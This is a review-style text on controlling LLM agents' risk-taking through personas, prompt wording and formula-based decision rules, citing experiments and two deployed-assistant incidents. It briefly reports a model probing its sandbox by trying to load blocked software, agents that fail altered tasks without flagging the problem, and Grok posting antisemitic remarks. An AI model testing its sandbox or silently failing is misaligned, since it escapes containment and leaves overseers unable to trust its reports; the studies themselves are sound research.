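*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a finer test of personas. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model much larger than those in many studies of risk control. An agent chose one of nine locations in each of 120 rounds. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. Higher-numbered locations were closer to a predator, and an agent lost 10 points if attacked. The agents knew the rewards and the loss but had to learn the chance of attack from experience.

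The researchers fitted a curve to each agent's choices. It values a location with reward R and an estimated probability V of staying safe at

Q = V × R^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ

An agent with a θ of 1 is risk-neutral, while a lower θ makes it risk-averse and a higher θ makes it risk-seeking. Suppose location 5, worth 25 points, is safe 60% of the time. With θ at 1, its value is 15 − 4 = 11, far more than the 1 point from a completely safe location 1. With θ at 0.33, its value is about 0.88, so the agent stays at location 1.

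Okada and colleagues wrote eight personas, none of which mentioned the task, and ran 50 agents with each. The table orders the personas by the average θ of their agents.

| What the persona describes | Fitted θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; intends to take the safe option | 0.00 |
| Risk-taking is generally unwise; leans towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| The best choice has the highest average payoff; weighs gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
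| A fair risk is worth taking if it pays off on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; leans towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Taking risks for a large reward is worthwhile; intends to be bold | 1.46 |

The order is nearly what a reader of the texts would expect. Across the five personas that the researchers designed as a ladder, the rank correlation between a persona's position and its agents' θ was 0.94. The personas worked badly for choosing a particular amount of risk, though. The two most cautious ones differ in strength, but every agent with either of them chose location 1 in every round, so these agents never went near the predators or learned anything about them. The three boldest personas were also hard to tell apart, partly because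 the fitting procedure capped θ at 1.5. No persona produced a θ between 0.70 and 1.40, the range that contains risk neutrality.

The third persona in the table is close to a textbook definition of risk neutrality, which should give a θ of 1. It gave 0.33, and the researchers then used it as their risk-averse profile. In the main experiment, agents told to value the highest average payoff earned 7.7 points a round when playing alone, while agents with the bold persona earned 14.7. Some of the apparent aversion may come from mistaken beliefs about the predators, which the fitted curve can only partly separate from attitude to risk, but either way an operator would not get the behaviour the prompt described.

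These results show that a response can be strong without being calibrated. It is strong if changing the instruction changes behaviour a lot, and calibrated if the behaviour matches the amount of risk the instruction describes. Llama-3.3-70B responded strongly to the personas, moving from an average location of 3.1 under the averse profile to 7.2 under the risky one. But it failed to maximise the average payoff, which shows that it was poorly calibrated. A strong response could be enough for an operator who only needs a cautious mode and a bold mode, but not for one who needs losses to stay within a particular limit.

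The persona also did not keep the agent's behaviour constant once another agent was involved. When Okada and colleagues paired agents and sent each pair to the midpoint of its two choices, the more cautious partner moved about 0.7 of a location towards the bolder one. The bolder partner moved about half as far towards the cautious one.

In a smaller pilot, the researchers compared their personas with plain labels such as "a moderately risk-tolerant person". The labels did just as well, covering a range of θ from 0 to 1.35 with a rank correlation of 0.93, so elaborate descriptions may add little to a short label. Descriptions of general personality covered a narrower range, from 0.07 to 0.92. Okada and colleagues also criticise these descriptions for changing how the agents learned, but in their own figures the personas and labels changed it by a similar or greater amount.

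Personality is an even less dependable control across models. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) varied the "Big Five" personality traits, concentrating on openness to experience, which in people is associated with taking more risk for gains. They set its level with graded adjectives, asked models for the sure sum they would accept in place of each gamble, and fitted a utility curve x^α to the answers. A higher α means more appetite for risky gains.

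Openness correlated positively with α in GPT-4o (a rank correlation of 0.52) and Claude 3 Sonnet (0.41), but negatively in Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.33) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.51). An operator who moved an "open-minded" persona from GPT-4o to Gemini 1.5 Flash would have shifted risk-taking in the wrong direction. Even in GPT-4o the control was limited, because no level of openness made the model risk-seeking for gains in absolute terms. The other four traits had no significant effect on GPT-4o's α.

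GPT-4 Turbo's appetite for risk rose with openness when only the qualifier changed, for example from "a bit" to "very", but this pattern did not hold where the adjective switched to its opposite. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the directions of these effects are unlikely to hold for current models. Still, the effects did not transfer between models, which is a good reason to name the risk attitude directly instead of relying on a trait that correlates with it in people.

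### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

Barkan and colleagues tested how models respond to stated payoffs by offering them coding contracts with $1 to gain or lose on each. These payoffs imply accepting a contract when the chance of success is above 50%, but the models required better odds. The prompt's advice to decline when unsure may explain part of this. The models were also overconfident, so even one that applied the 50% threshold exactly would have accepted contracts it should have declined.

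Stating the payoffs therefore makes a deviation easy to detect but does not prevent it. Barkan and colleagues also kept the penalty at $1, so their experiment cannot show whether a larger penalty would have made the models more selective. A direct test would put the same questions to a model with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The model should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, and its stated confidence in the answers it gives should be above 50%, 75% and 90% respectively. The tester should also check what share of those answers are correct, because a model that answers only when it is 90% confident but is right 70% of the time has obeyed the instruction and will still lose points.

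### Prompts assembled by a program

An operator can have a program choose the prompt text at each step according to the agent's situation, rather than keep one fixed instruction. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) describes such a system, built for debates about public policy. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and each had a role such as farmer or conservationist.

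Three numbers between 0 and 2 set how much an agent should emphasise its role, the conversation so far and evidence from a collection of documents. The program sorts each number into a low, middle or high band and gives the model the matching instruction, not the number itself. For evidence, the agent is told in the low band that documents are optional, in the middle band to support its main claims, and in the high band to give concrete evidence before any conclusion. The program can also change the numbers during the debate. For example, it lowers the evidence number by 0.1 each round but raises it by 0.2 if the agent used no evidence in its previous reply.

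The number affects behaviour only through text that the model must interpret, although this resembles parametric control. The control is also coarser than it looks, because weights of 0.9 and 1.2 fall in the same band and produce the same instruction, while moving from 1.2 to 1.3 changes it.

Bo and colleagues combined the weights with no reply template, with a light template that called for one or two pieces of evidence, and with a structured template that called for an analysis of the debate first. In the land-use debates, the shares of replies that used evidence were as follows.

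| Evidence weight | No template | Light template | Structured template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 28% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 28% | 17% |

Without a template, the high setting tripled the use of evidence, and the low setting made no difference. With the light template, agents used the most evidence at the lowest weight. So other text in the prompt can cancel or reverse an instruction's effect, even when a program always selects the right instruction. The role weight was more dependable at its high end, where raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 made agents contradict the previous speaker more often under all three templates.

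The program always chooses the same text for the same state, so there is no uncertainty about which instruction the agent receives, and the operator can log and replay each choice. Three bands for each of three weights, combined with three templates, give 81 combinations, and an operator could test them all before deployment. The model's response to each combination remains uncertain, as does its response to the rest of the prompt, which changes every round.

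A program could monitor a trading agent's losses and switch the agent to a more cautious persona once they passed 5% of the account. It could also select personas by their measured effects instead of their wording. An operator who wanted a θ of about 0.6 from the agents of Okada and colleagues would choose the persona that accepts a fair risk when it pays off, because its measured θ was 0.57. None of the eight personas would suit an operator who wanted risk neutrality. Operators would need to repeat these measurements for every new model and task.

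A program can go further and simplify the question the model has to answer. Zhu and colleagues replaced the sealed bid with a price that rose from zero in steps of 50 cents. At each step the program showed the agent the current price and asked whether to stay in. The agent only had to judge whether the price had reached the item's value, and no longer had to think about rival bids. Gemma's average shortfall fell from $5.30 to $0.30 and GPT-4o's from $3.30 to $0.50, and no agent stayed in much beyond the item's value. Unlike in a system where a formula sets the trade size, the model still made every decision, but each decision left much less room for misinterpretation.

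## How much the wording of an instruction matters

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's output to change when the wording, order or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. It is the opposite of the paraphrase invariance described earlier. It matters even to an operator who never rewrites a prompt, because many other wordings would have seemed equally good. If those wordings lead to different behaviour, an operator who tests only the chosen one learns little about the risk profile it describes. The operator also does not control the wording of users' messages and documents.

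Some sensitivity to wording is necessary, because an instruction works only if its text affects the output. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes undirected sensitivity from movement in the direction that a prompt emphasises. Suppose a trading agent with a neutral prompt buys in 50 of 100 situations. Under a cautious prompt, 16 of those purchases become holds, but 14 holds become purchases. The prompt has changed 30 decisions but reduced the number of purchases by only two, so it gives the operator hardly any control over how cautiously the agent trades, even though the agent is sensitive to it.

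Sclar et al. (2023) reported that formatting alone could change a model's performance considerably. Zhuo et al. (2024) and Chatterjee et al. (2024) published scores for comparing how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) recounts an early case in which labelling the options of a science test with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models.

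### Why the same meaning can produce a different answer

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, the last position in the text holds a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the remaining layers use to predict the next token. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) treats the remaining layers as a function that turns a hidden state h into the log probability of a particular next token y. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt, h₁ the one for a paraphrase, and Δh the difference between them.

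A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and slopes at that point. If only the first-order term is kept, the effect of the paraphrase is

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

where π is the model's probability and the gradient ∇ lists how quickly the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

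|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.5 and the two hidden states are 2 apart. The log probability can then change by at most 1. A fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7, so an action with a probability of 60% could drop to 22%. It could also stay at 60% if the hidden state moved in a direction that doesn't affect this token, so the inequality gives only the maximum effect of a paraphrase.

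Liu and Chu measured both lengths in eleven open models of up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the limit rose. They contrast this with an image classifier whose middle layers move pictures of the same class closer together, and conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

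The contrast with the image classifier is weaker than it looks, because Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which could account for part of the growing distance. A first-order approximation is also least reliable when the two points are far apart. The analysis explains how paraphrases can lead to different outputs, but it does not establish that models actively separate them.

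Its comparison of different edits is more useful in practice. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonym substitutions. A typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact. Reordering the template's tokens also had more effect than replacing one. An operator who tests only neat paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much an agent's behaviour varies with what real users type.

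Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, divide the output into contributions from combinations of words. Their starting point is the score v = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. They hide some of the words, record the score, and repeat this for every possible selection of visible words. The interaction effect of a set of words S is what those words contribute together, beyond the contributions of all the smaller sets within it:

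I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S. Take the phrase "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, and suppose the score for the answer "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both. The interaction of the two words is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. Most of the score comes from the combination, as it should with an idiom. All the effects together add up exactly to the model's score, and in practice a small share of them accounts for nearly all of it.

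Qin and colleagues then compared the effects under pairs of templates that differed only in details such as capital letters. One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched the model from the correct answer to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had supported the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

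When changing the template changed the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed similar. Even when the answer stayed the same, most important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Two wordings can therefore produce the same answer through quite different internal contributions, so agreement on one question is weak evidence that they will agree on the next.

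To compare models, Qin and colleagues divided the change in each important interaction by its average size under the two templates, then took the mean. The pair "lay" and "eggs" would score about 0.03, and the set of four words would score 2, the maximum. The averages for 50 open models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Any reversal of sign scores 2, even if both effects are small, so these high averages are less informative than the ranking of the models.

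Four factors reduced sensitivity:

- **Instruction training.** Almost all models trained to follow instructions or to chat were less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- **Size.** Within a family, larger models were less sensitive.
- **Dense architecture.** Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. This held even when the two kinds used a similar number of weights per token. A change of template may send the text through different sub-networks.
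- **Examples in the prompt.** Adding solved examples reduced sensitivity in every model tested, and for most models the first example made the largest difference.

The same patterns appeared when Qin and colleagues used real paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions between many words were the most sensitive to begin with and improved little. A long conditional instruction, such as "reduce the position if volatility rises, unless the client has asked to hold it", might therefore be more fragile than several short ones, although Qin and colleagues did not test that.

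Someone who rents a model can choose a larger one, but of the four remedies, only adding examples changes the prompt. The drawback for a risk profile is that an example also shows the agent how much risk to take. The coin-toss examples described earlier would stabilise the agent's behaviour around whatever price they contained.

### What rewording does to agents

Most studies of prompt sensitivity use questions with one correct answer. An agent makes a series of choices, often with several acceptable options at each step, so wording has more opportunities to affect what it does.

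In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in folders of fictional public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, and gave them open-ended instructions. The main experiment used ten models, and its instructions included "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." The researchers counted a run as productive if the agent created something or set itself a task. They also classified each file an agent wrote as boilerplate, content that agreed with the records, or content that contradicted them.

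They then reworded both instructions in two ways and tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four settings, with ten runs for each combination. The kind of outcome stayed the same across all 320 runs. Llama wrote only boilerplate under every wording, and the files Qwen wrote always agreed with the records. But Llama's production rate ranged from 30% to 100%.

| Instruction given to Llama-3.1-8B | Governance | Healthcare | Education | Environment |
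|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do whatever you would like to do." | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| "It is entirely up to you what you do." | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| "No task has been assigned to you." | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| "There is currently no task for you to complete." | 90% | 70% | 70% | 90% |

Telling the agent it may do anything is a different instruction from telling it there is no task, so the full range overstates the effect of paraphrasing, and the fair comparisons are within each pair. With the two permissions, the agent produced something in 38 and 35 of 40 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. With the two statements that there was no task, it produced something in 17 and 32 of 40 runs. That gap is too large for chance, and it has the same direction in all four settings.

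Results can differ between runs of the same instruction. When Kozachek and Srivastava ran "Do what you want." a second time in the governance setting, with the same 15 random seeds, Llama's production rate rose from 53% to 100%. Anyone who had tested one wording in the first batch and a paraphrase in the second would have wrongly attributed the difference to the paraphrase.

Wording also affected behaviour that an operator would want to keep rare. In a nearly empty test environment, one of the two models tested the limits of its sandbox in about three turns per run, for instance by trying to load blocked software. It almost stopped doing this when the instruction was reworded. A safety test that uses a single wording could therefore miss such behaviour or exaggerate it. Still, the choice of model mattered more than the instruction. Among the ten models in the main experiment, production rates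 under open-ended instructions ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested paraphrased tasks, on 15 more recent models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided an agent's success rate on the paraphrases by its success rate on the originals. Most of the models coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, but their robustness to paraphrases varied widely, and the newest models were only modestly better. The measure is lenient, because an agent that failed ten tasks after rewording but solved ten it had previously failed would get a perfect score.

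*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2026 on 25 professional tasks from the APEX-Agents benchmark and 25 tool-use tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Each task had twelve altered versions, which removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

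| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Toolathlon, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |

Most of the edits changed what the agent knew, so these losses don't strictly measure prompt sensitivity. Adding irrelevant material was the closest to a neutral edit, since it left the correct solution unchanged. On APEX-Agents, it was the most damaging of the three types of edit for the five models with detailed results. An operator who keeps adding lines to a system prompt may be doing something similar.

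Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when the tasks were altered, but the individual figures are uncertain. Each model attempted each unaltered task only once, so an original Toolathlon score of 32, or 8 successes in 25 tasks, has a 95% range of about 18 points either way. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. A model's robustness on one benchmark did little to predict its robustness on the other.

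Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a possible problem. Operators should not count on an agent to report that an edit has confused it.

### Whether the scoring method creates the sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to the option labels and counts the most probable label as the answer, without letting the model write one. Under some templates, a model might begin with "The answer is" instead of a letter, so comparing labels may misrepresent what it would have answered. Other methods search the reply for an exact string and miss correct answers that are worded differently.

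One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates each. On a science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by the probability the model assigned to them, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged whether they matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The same change raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

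A language model used as a judge might itself be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which judges chose the better of two responses under two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. But choosing between two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution, and human raters largely agreed with the judge in the study by Hua and colleagues.

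Those human ratings also show the limits of the argument. The raters marked answers to the same questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were correct under some templates and incorrect under others, and for one set of difficult science questions the figure was 48%. Average accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Averages matter for ranking models on a benchmark, but an operator whose agent is about to place a large order also cares about the individual decision.

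Changing the prompt made little difference to leading models' scores on at least one demanding test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three conditions on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test: no system prompt, an expert persona and a restricted answer format. Claude Opus 4 scored between 97.8% and 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 97.8% and 98.6%. Neither these models nor GPT-5 showed a significant difference between conditions, but a model that gets nearly every question right has little room to vary. The study also found no significant effect in its smaller models, so the result is not evidence that only leading models have become robust to such changes.

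The objection is strongest for questions with fixed answers and weaker for trading decisions. The program records the number of shares, so no judge has to interpret the trade. The instruction "be cautious" also has no single correct level of risk, so a more capable agent will not necessarily behave more consistently across different wordings. Scoring can still create an apparent effect. If a new wording makes the agent reply in a form that the program cannot read, and the program treats unreadable replies as "hold", the agent will seem more cautious.

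Evidence on risk choices is mixed. In the lotteries of Mikaelson and colleagues, rewording barely affected several leading models, which could calculate the expected value and follow it. But in the market test by Cao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's actions differed detectably in 44% of comparisons between risk profiles that had the same meaning but different wording. The studies used different models and tasks, so they cannot show whether a leading model would consistently follow a verbal risk profile in a market without stated odds.

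### Two prompt edits that reached users

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make the new model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality.

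After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The line was meant to shorten text, but it also made code worse, which is a side effect in the sense used earlier.

Users' complaints cannot show how much harm the prompt line did, because two other changes had affected the product in the preceding weeks. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, and a software bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Operators can also misjudge controls outside the prompt, as Anthropic did with the effort setting. Internal tests had indicated only a slight loss of intelligence at the lower level, but users noticed the difference, and Anthropic reversed the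 change after about a month.

The other case had worse consequences. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI said an outdated instruction had led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, and blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model.

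Both edits changed the meaning of the instructions, so neither case shows prompt sensitivity in the strict sense. The cases show that a few lines can alter a deployed assistant in ways its maker did not intend, but not how often this happens, because companies rarely explain harmless edits publicly. Both accounts also come from the companies responsible, which have an interest in blaming an instruction instead of their model.

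### Testing a wording before relying on it

An operator can write five or more versions of each risk profile, run each version several times and report the spread of the results along with the average. At least one person should check that the versions mean the same thing. Some versions should change the order and layout, and any test of text from users should include typing errors. The operator should also interleave the runs of different versions. Otherwise, a change in how the provider serves the model could look like an effect of wording, as it might have in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment.

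Some of the difference between wordings comes from chance variation between runs. Suppose five wordings of a cautious profile, with ten runs each, produce average orders of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 3.1 and 2.2% of wealth. The variance of these averages is 0.25. If single decisions under the same wording have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, chance contributes about 0.8²/10 = 0.064 of this. The remaining 0.186 is the estimated variance due to wording, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points.

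This standard deviation of 0.43 limits how finely the operator can set the profile. Suppose the next, more cautious profile should reduce orders by 1 point, and its wordings vary by the same amount. The difference between one wording from each profile has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.43, or about 0.61. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the wording from the more cautious profile will lead to larger orders about 5% of the time. With profiles only half a point apart, this will happen about 21% of the time. An operator who finds that profiles overlap this much should use fewer levels, or choose one wording per level by its measured effect and keep it fixed.

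An instruction needs retesting when anything around it changes, even if its wording stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time, because an agent's reliability can decline as its environment changes. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It continues to remove lines one at a time to measure each line's effect, and it gradually releases changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also applies changes meant for one model only to that model.

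Such tests can be cheap. Kozachek and Srivastava paid about $120 for 2,400 runs, or 5 cents a run. At that price, testing five wordings of each of five risk levels ten times would cost $12.50. Longer tasks and more expensive models would cost more, but an operator could rerun a smaller version of the test after every edit and model update.

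## Giving the decision to a rule with explicit parameters

An operator who cannot find a reliable wording for a risk profile can instead use a decision rule, in which the model only scores the news and a formula applies the risk parameter. The model never receives the parameter, so it can't misinterpret it, but it can still score the news incorrectly.

### The model scores and a formula decides

Cao and colleagues built their simulator, the Semantic-Utility Model (SUM), on this principle. It has three types of private investors. Value investors look for shares priced low relative to the company's assets and earnings, momentum investors follow price trends, and noise investors react to the current mood. For the value investors, the language model reads company reports, news and forum posts, then scores the company's earnings, the quality of its assets and the state of the economy, each from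 −1 to 1. A program weights these scores at 40%, 30% and 30%, adds terms for the share's valuation and for interest rates, and uses the total as the expected return. A second formula converts the expected return into an order.

All investors of one type share the same scores. Each investor adds a small random error to the scores, to represent differences of opinion, and has its own risk parameter. Sharing scores saves a great deal of computation. With 500 investors over six trading days, SUM used about 0.53 million tokens, while two systems that called the model separately for each investor used 36.9 and 38.4 million. The totals for those two systems leave out some of their token use, so the gap is probably larger. An operator with a single agent would save less, but could still try every risk setting without calling the model again.

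### From a risk parameter to a position

A common formula for weighing gain against risk is mean-variance utility, which Cao and colleagues used in one of their tests:

U(w) = wR − (γ/2)w²σ²

Here w is the size of the position as a share of the account, R is the expected return, σ² is the variance of the return, and γ is the agent's risk aversion. The first term is the expected gain and the second is a penalty for risk. Doubling the position doubles the gain but quadruples the penalty, so beyond a certain size a larger position lowers utility. At that size the slope of U is zero:

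dU/dw = R − γσ²w = 0, which gives w* = R/(γσ²)

The second derivative, −γσ², is negative, so this point is a maximum. Suppose a share has an expected return of 5% and a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). With γ at 5, the best position is 0.05/(5 × 0.04), or 25% of the account. Doubling γ to 10 halves the position to 12.5%. At the optimum, the penalty always equals half the expected gain.

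An operator who wants a 20% position in this share can also solve the formula for γ, which gives γ = R/(w*σ²) = 0.05/(0.2 × 0.04) = 6.25. An operator using the personas described earlier could not calculate which one would produce a given position.

### Ten risk levels and five usable actions

In their test, Cao and colleagues defined ten levels, numbered from l = 0 (most cautious) to l = 9 (boldest). The risk aversion at each level is γ = 5 − 0.4l, and the expected return is R = (0.01 + 0.01l) × s, where s is a number that summarises the market signals. There are nine possible actions, from −100 to +100 percentage points in steps of 25. Because U is symmetrical around w*, the best available action is the one nearest to w*. With s = 1 and a variance of 0.04, the levels work out as follows.

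| Level | R | γ | w* | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 4.2 | 0.18 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 0.26 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3.4 | 0.37 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 0.67 | 75 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 2.2 | 0.91 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 1.79 | 100 |

The action never falls as the level rises, but five of the nine steps leave it unchanged. These ties lower Spearman's correlation from 1 to about 0.97.

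The formula buys only when the expected return is positive, so a favourable signal leaves five of the nine actions (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100), and the ten levels produce at least five ties. With a stronger signal, the top levels all lead to the same action. If s is 2, levels 5 to 9 all give 100. The grid also exaggerates small differences near the boundaries between actions. At level 4, a signal 3% stronger would move the action from 25 to 50.

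The levels also change expected return (R) and risk aversion (γ) together. From level 0 to level 9, w* grows about 36-fold, with a factor of 10 coming from the higher R and only about 3.6 from the lower γ. A bold agent in this test is therefore bold mainly because it expects a higher return from the same signal. If R stayed at 0.05 and only γ changed, the actions would run from 25 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, and the five most cautious levels would all choose 25. Holding R fixed would let an operator adjust the agent's attitude to risk without changing its beliefs about the market.

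### Five descriptions against five numbers

Cao and colleagues compared SUM with two earlier simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket, which they adapted to the same market. In both, the model reads the investor's risk profile and writes the order itself. TwinMarket also prompts it to state a belief and an intention first. All three systems ran on Qwen3-8B.

The SUM investors in this comparison use a different formula from the mean-variance one. The size of a trade, as a share of wealth, is

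z* = m × tanh(μ/γ)

where μ is the expected return after the investor's random error, and m is the largest trade allowed: 60% of wealth for value investors, 70% for momentum investors and 50% for noise investors. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. For a value investor with μ at 0.05, the five settings of γ in the test (0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) would give trades of 51, 41, 33, 28 and 24% of wealth.

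The other two systems received the five levels as the written profiles described earlier. Each system made ten decisions at each level for each investor type, for a total of 450 decisions. The table gives the correlation between caution and average order size, the adjacent inversion rate, and the average standard deviation of orders at the same level.

| System | Investor type | Rank correlation | Inversion rate | Spread (% of wealth) |
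|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockAgent | Value | −0.90 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| StockAgent | Momentum | −0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| StockAgent | Noise | −0.97 | 0 | 0.8 |
| TwinMarket | Value | −0.30 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
| TwinMarket | Momentum | −0.67 | 0.25 | 5.8 |
| TwinMarket | Noise | −0.90 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| SUM | Value | −1.00 | 0 | 0.1 |
| SUM | Momentum | −1.00 | 0 | 1.1 |
| SUM | Noise | −1.00 | 0 | 0.1 |

Five of the six combinations with written profiles had reversals, some of them large. StockAgent's value investors placed average orders of 0.26% of wealth at the second most cautious level and 2.10% at the most cautious. TwinMarket's value investors averaged 0.91% at the boldest level and 3.65% at the middle one. With ten decisions per level and the average spreads in the table, both differences exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The momentum investors' orders vary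 much more, so a reversal would have to exceed about 5 percentage points to be clearly real, and some of their reversals may be noise.

The written profiles had an effect. All six correlations have the intended sign, although the one for TwinMarket's value investors is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.68).

Orders under the written profiles varied up to 50.4 times as much as SUM's for the same type of investor, though for momentum investors the ratio was between five and six. SUM normally stores the model's scores and reuses them. If all ten repeated decisions used the same stored scores, SUM's small spread reflects only the random error that the program adds, not how much the model's reading of the news varies.

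The records of the experiment are incomplete. An earlier draft gave the date (20 June 2025), the share, its return that day, an even split between stock and cash, and the random seed. The archived files for the main test no longer contain these settings, and Cao and colleagues mark them as needing confirmation. Several archived files identify the model only by an anonymous label, so the researchers themselves vouch for which model and sampler settings they used. The test appears to cover one share on one day, so the size of the reversals may differ under other conditions.

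### A result that follows from the formula

SUM's perfect ordering follows from its formula. A larger γ always makes μ/γ smaller, and tanh preserves the order. The correlation of −1 was predictable without running the experiment, provided the random errors stayed small and the program had no mistakes. The comparison is good evidence that written profiles are unreliable on Qwen3-8B, but for SUM it mainly checks that the program works.

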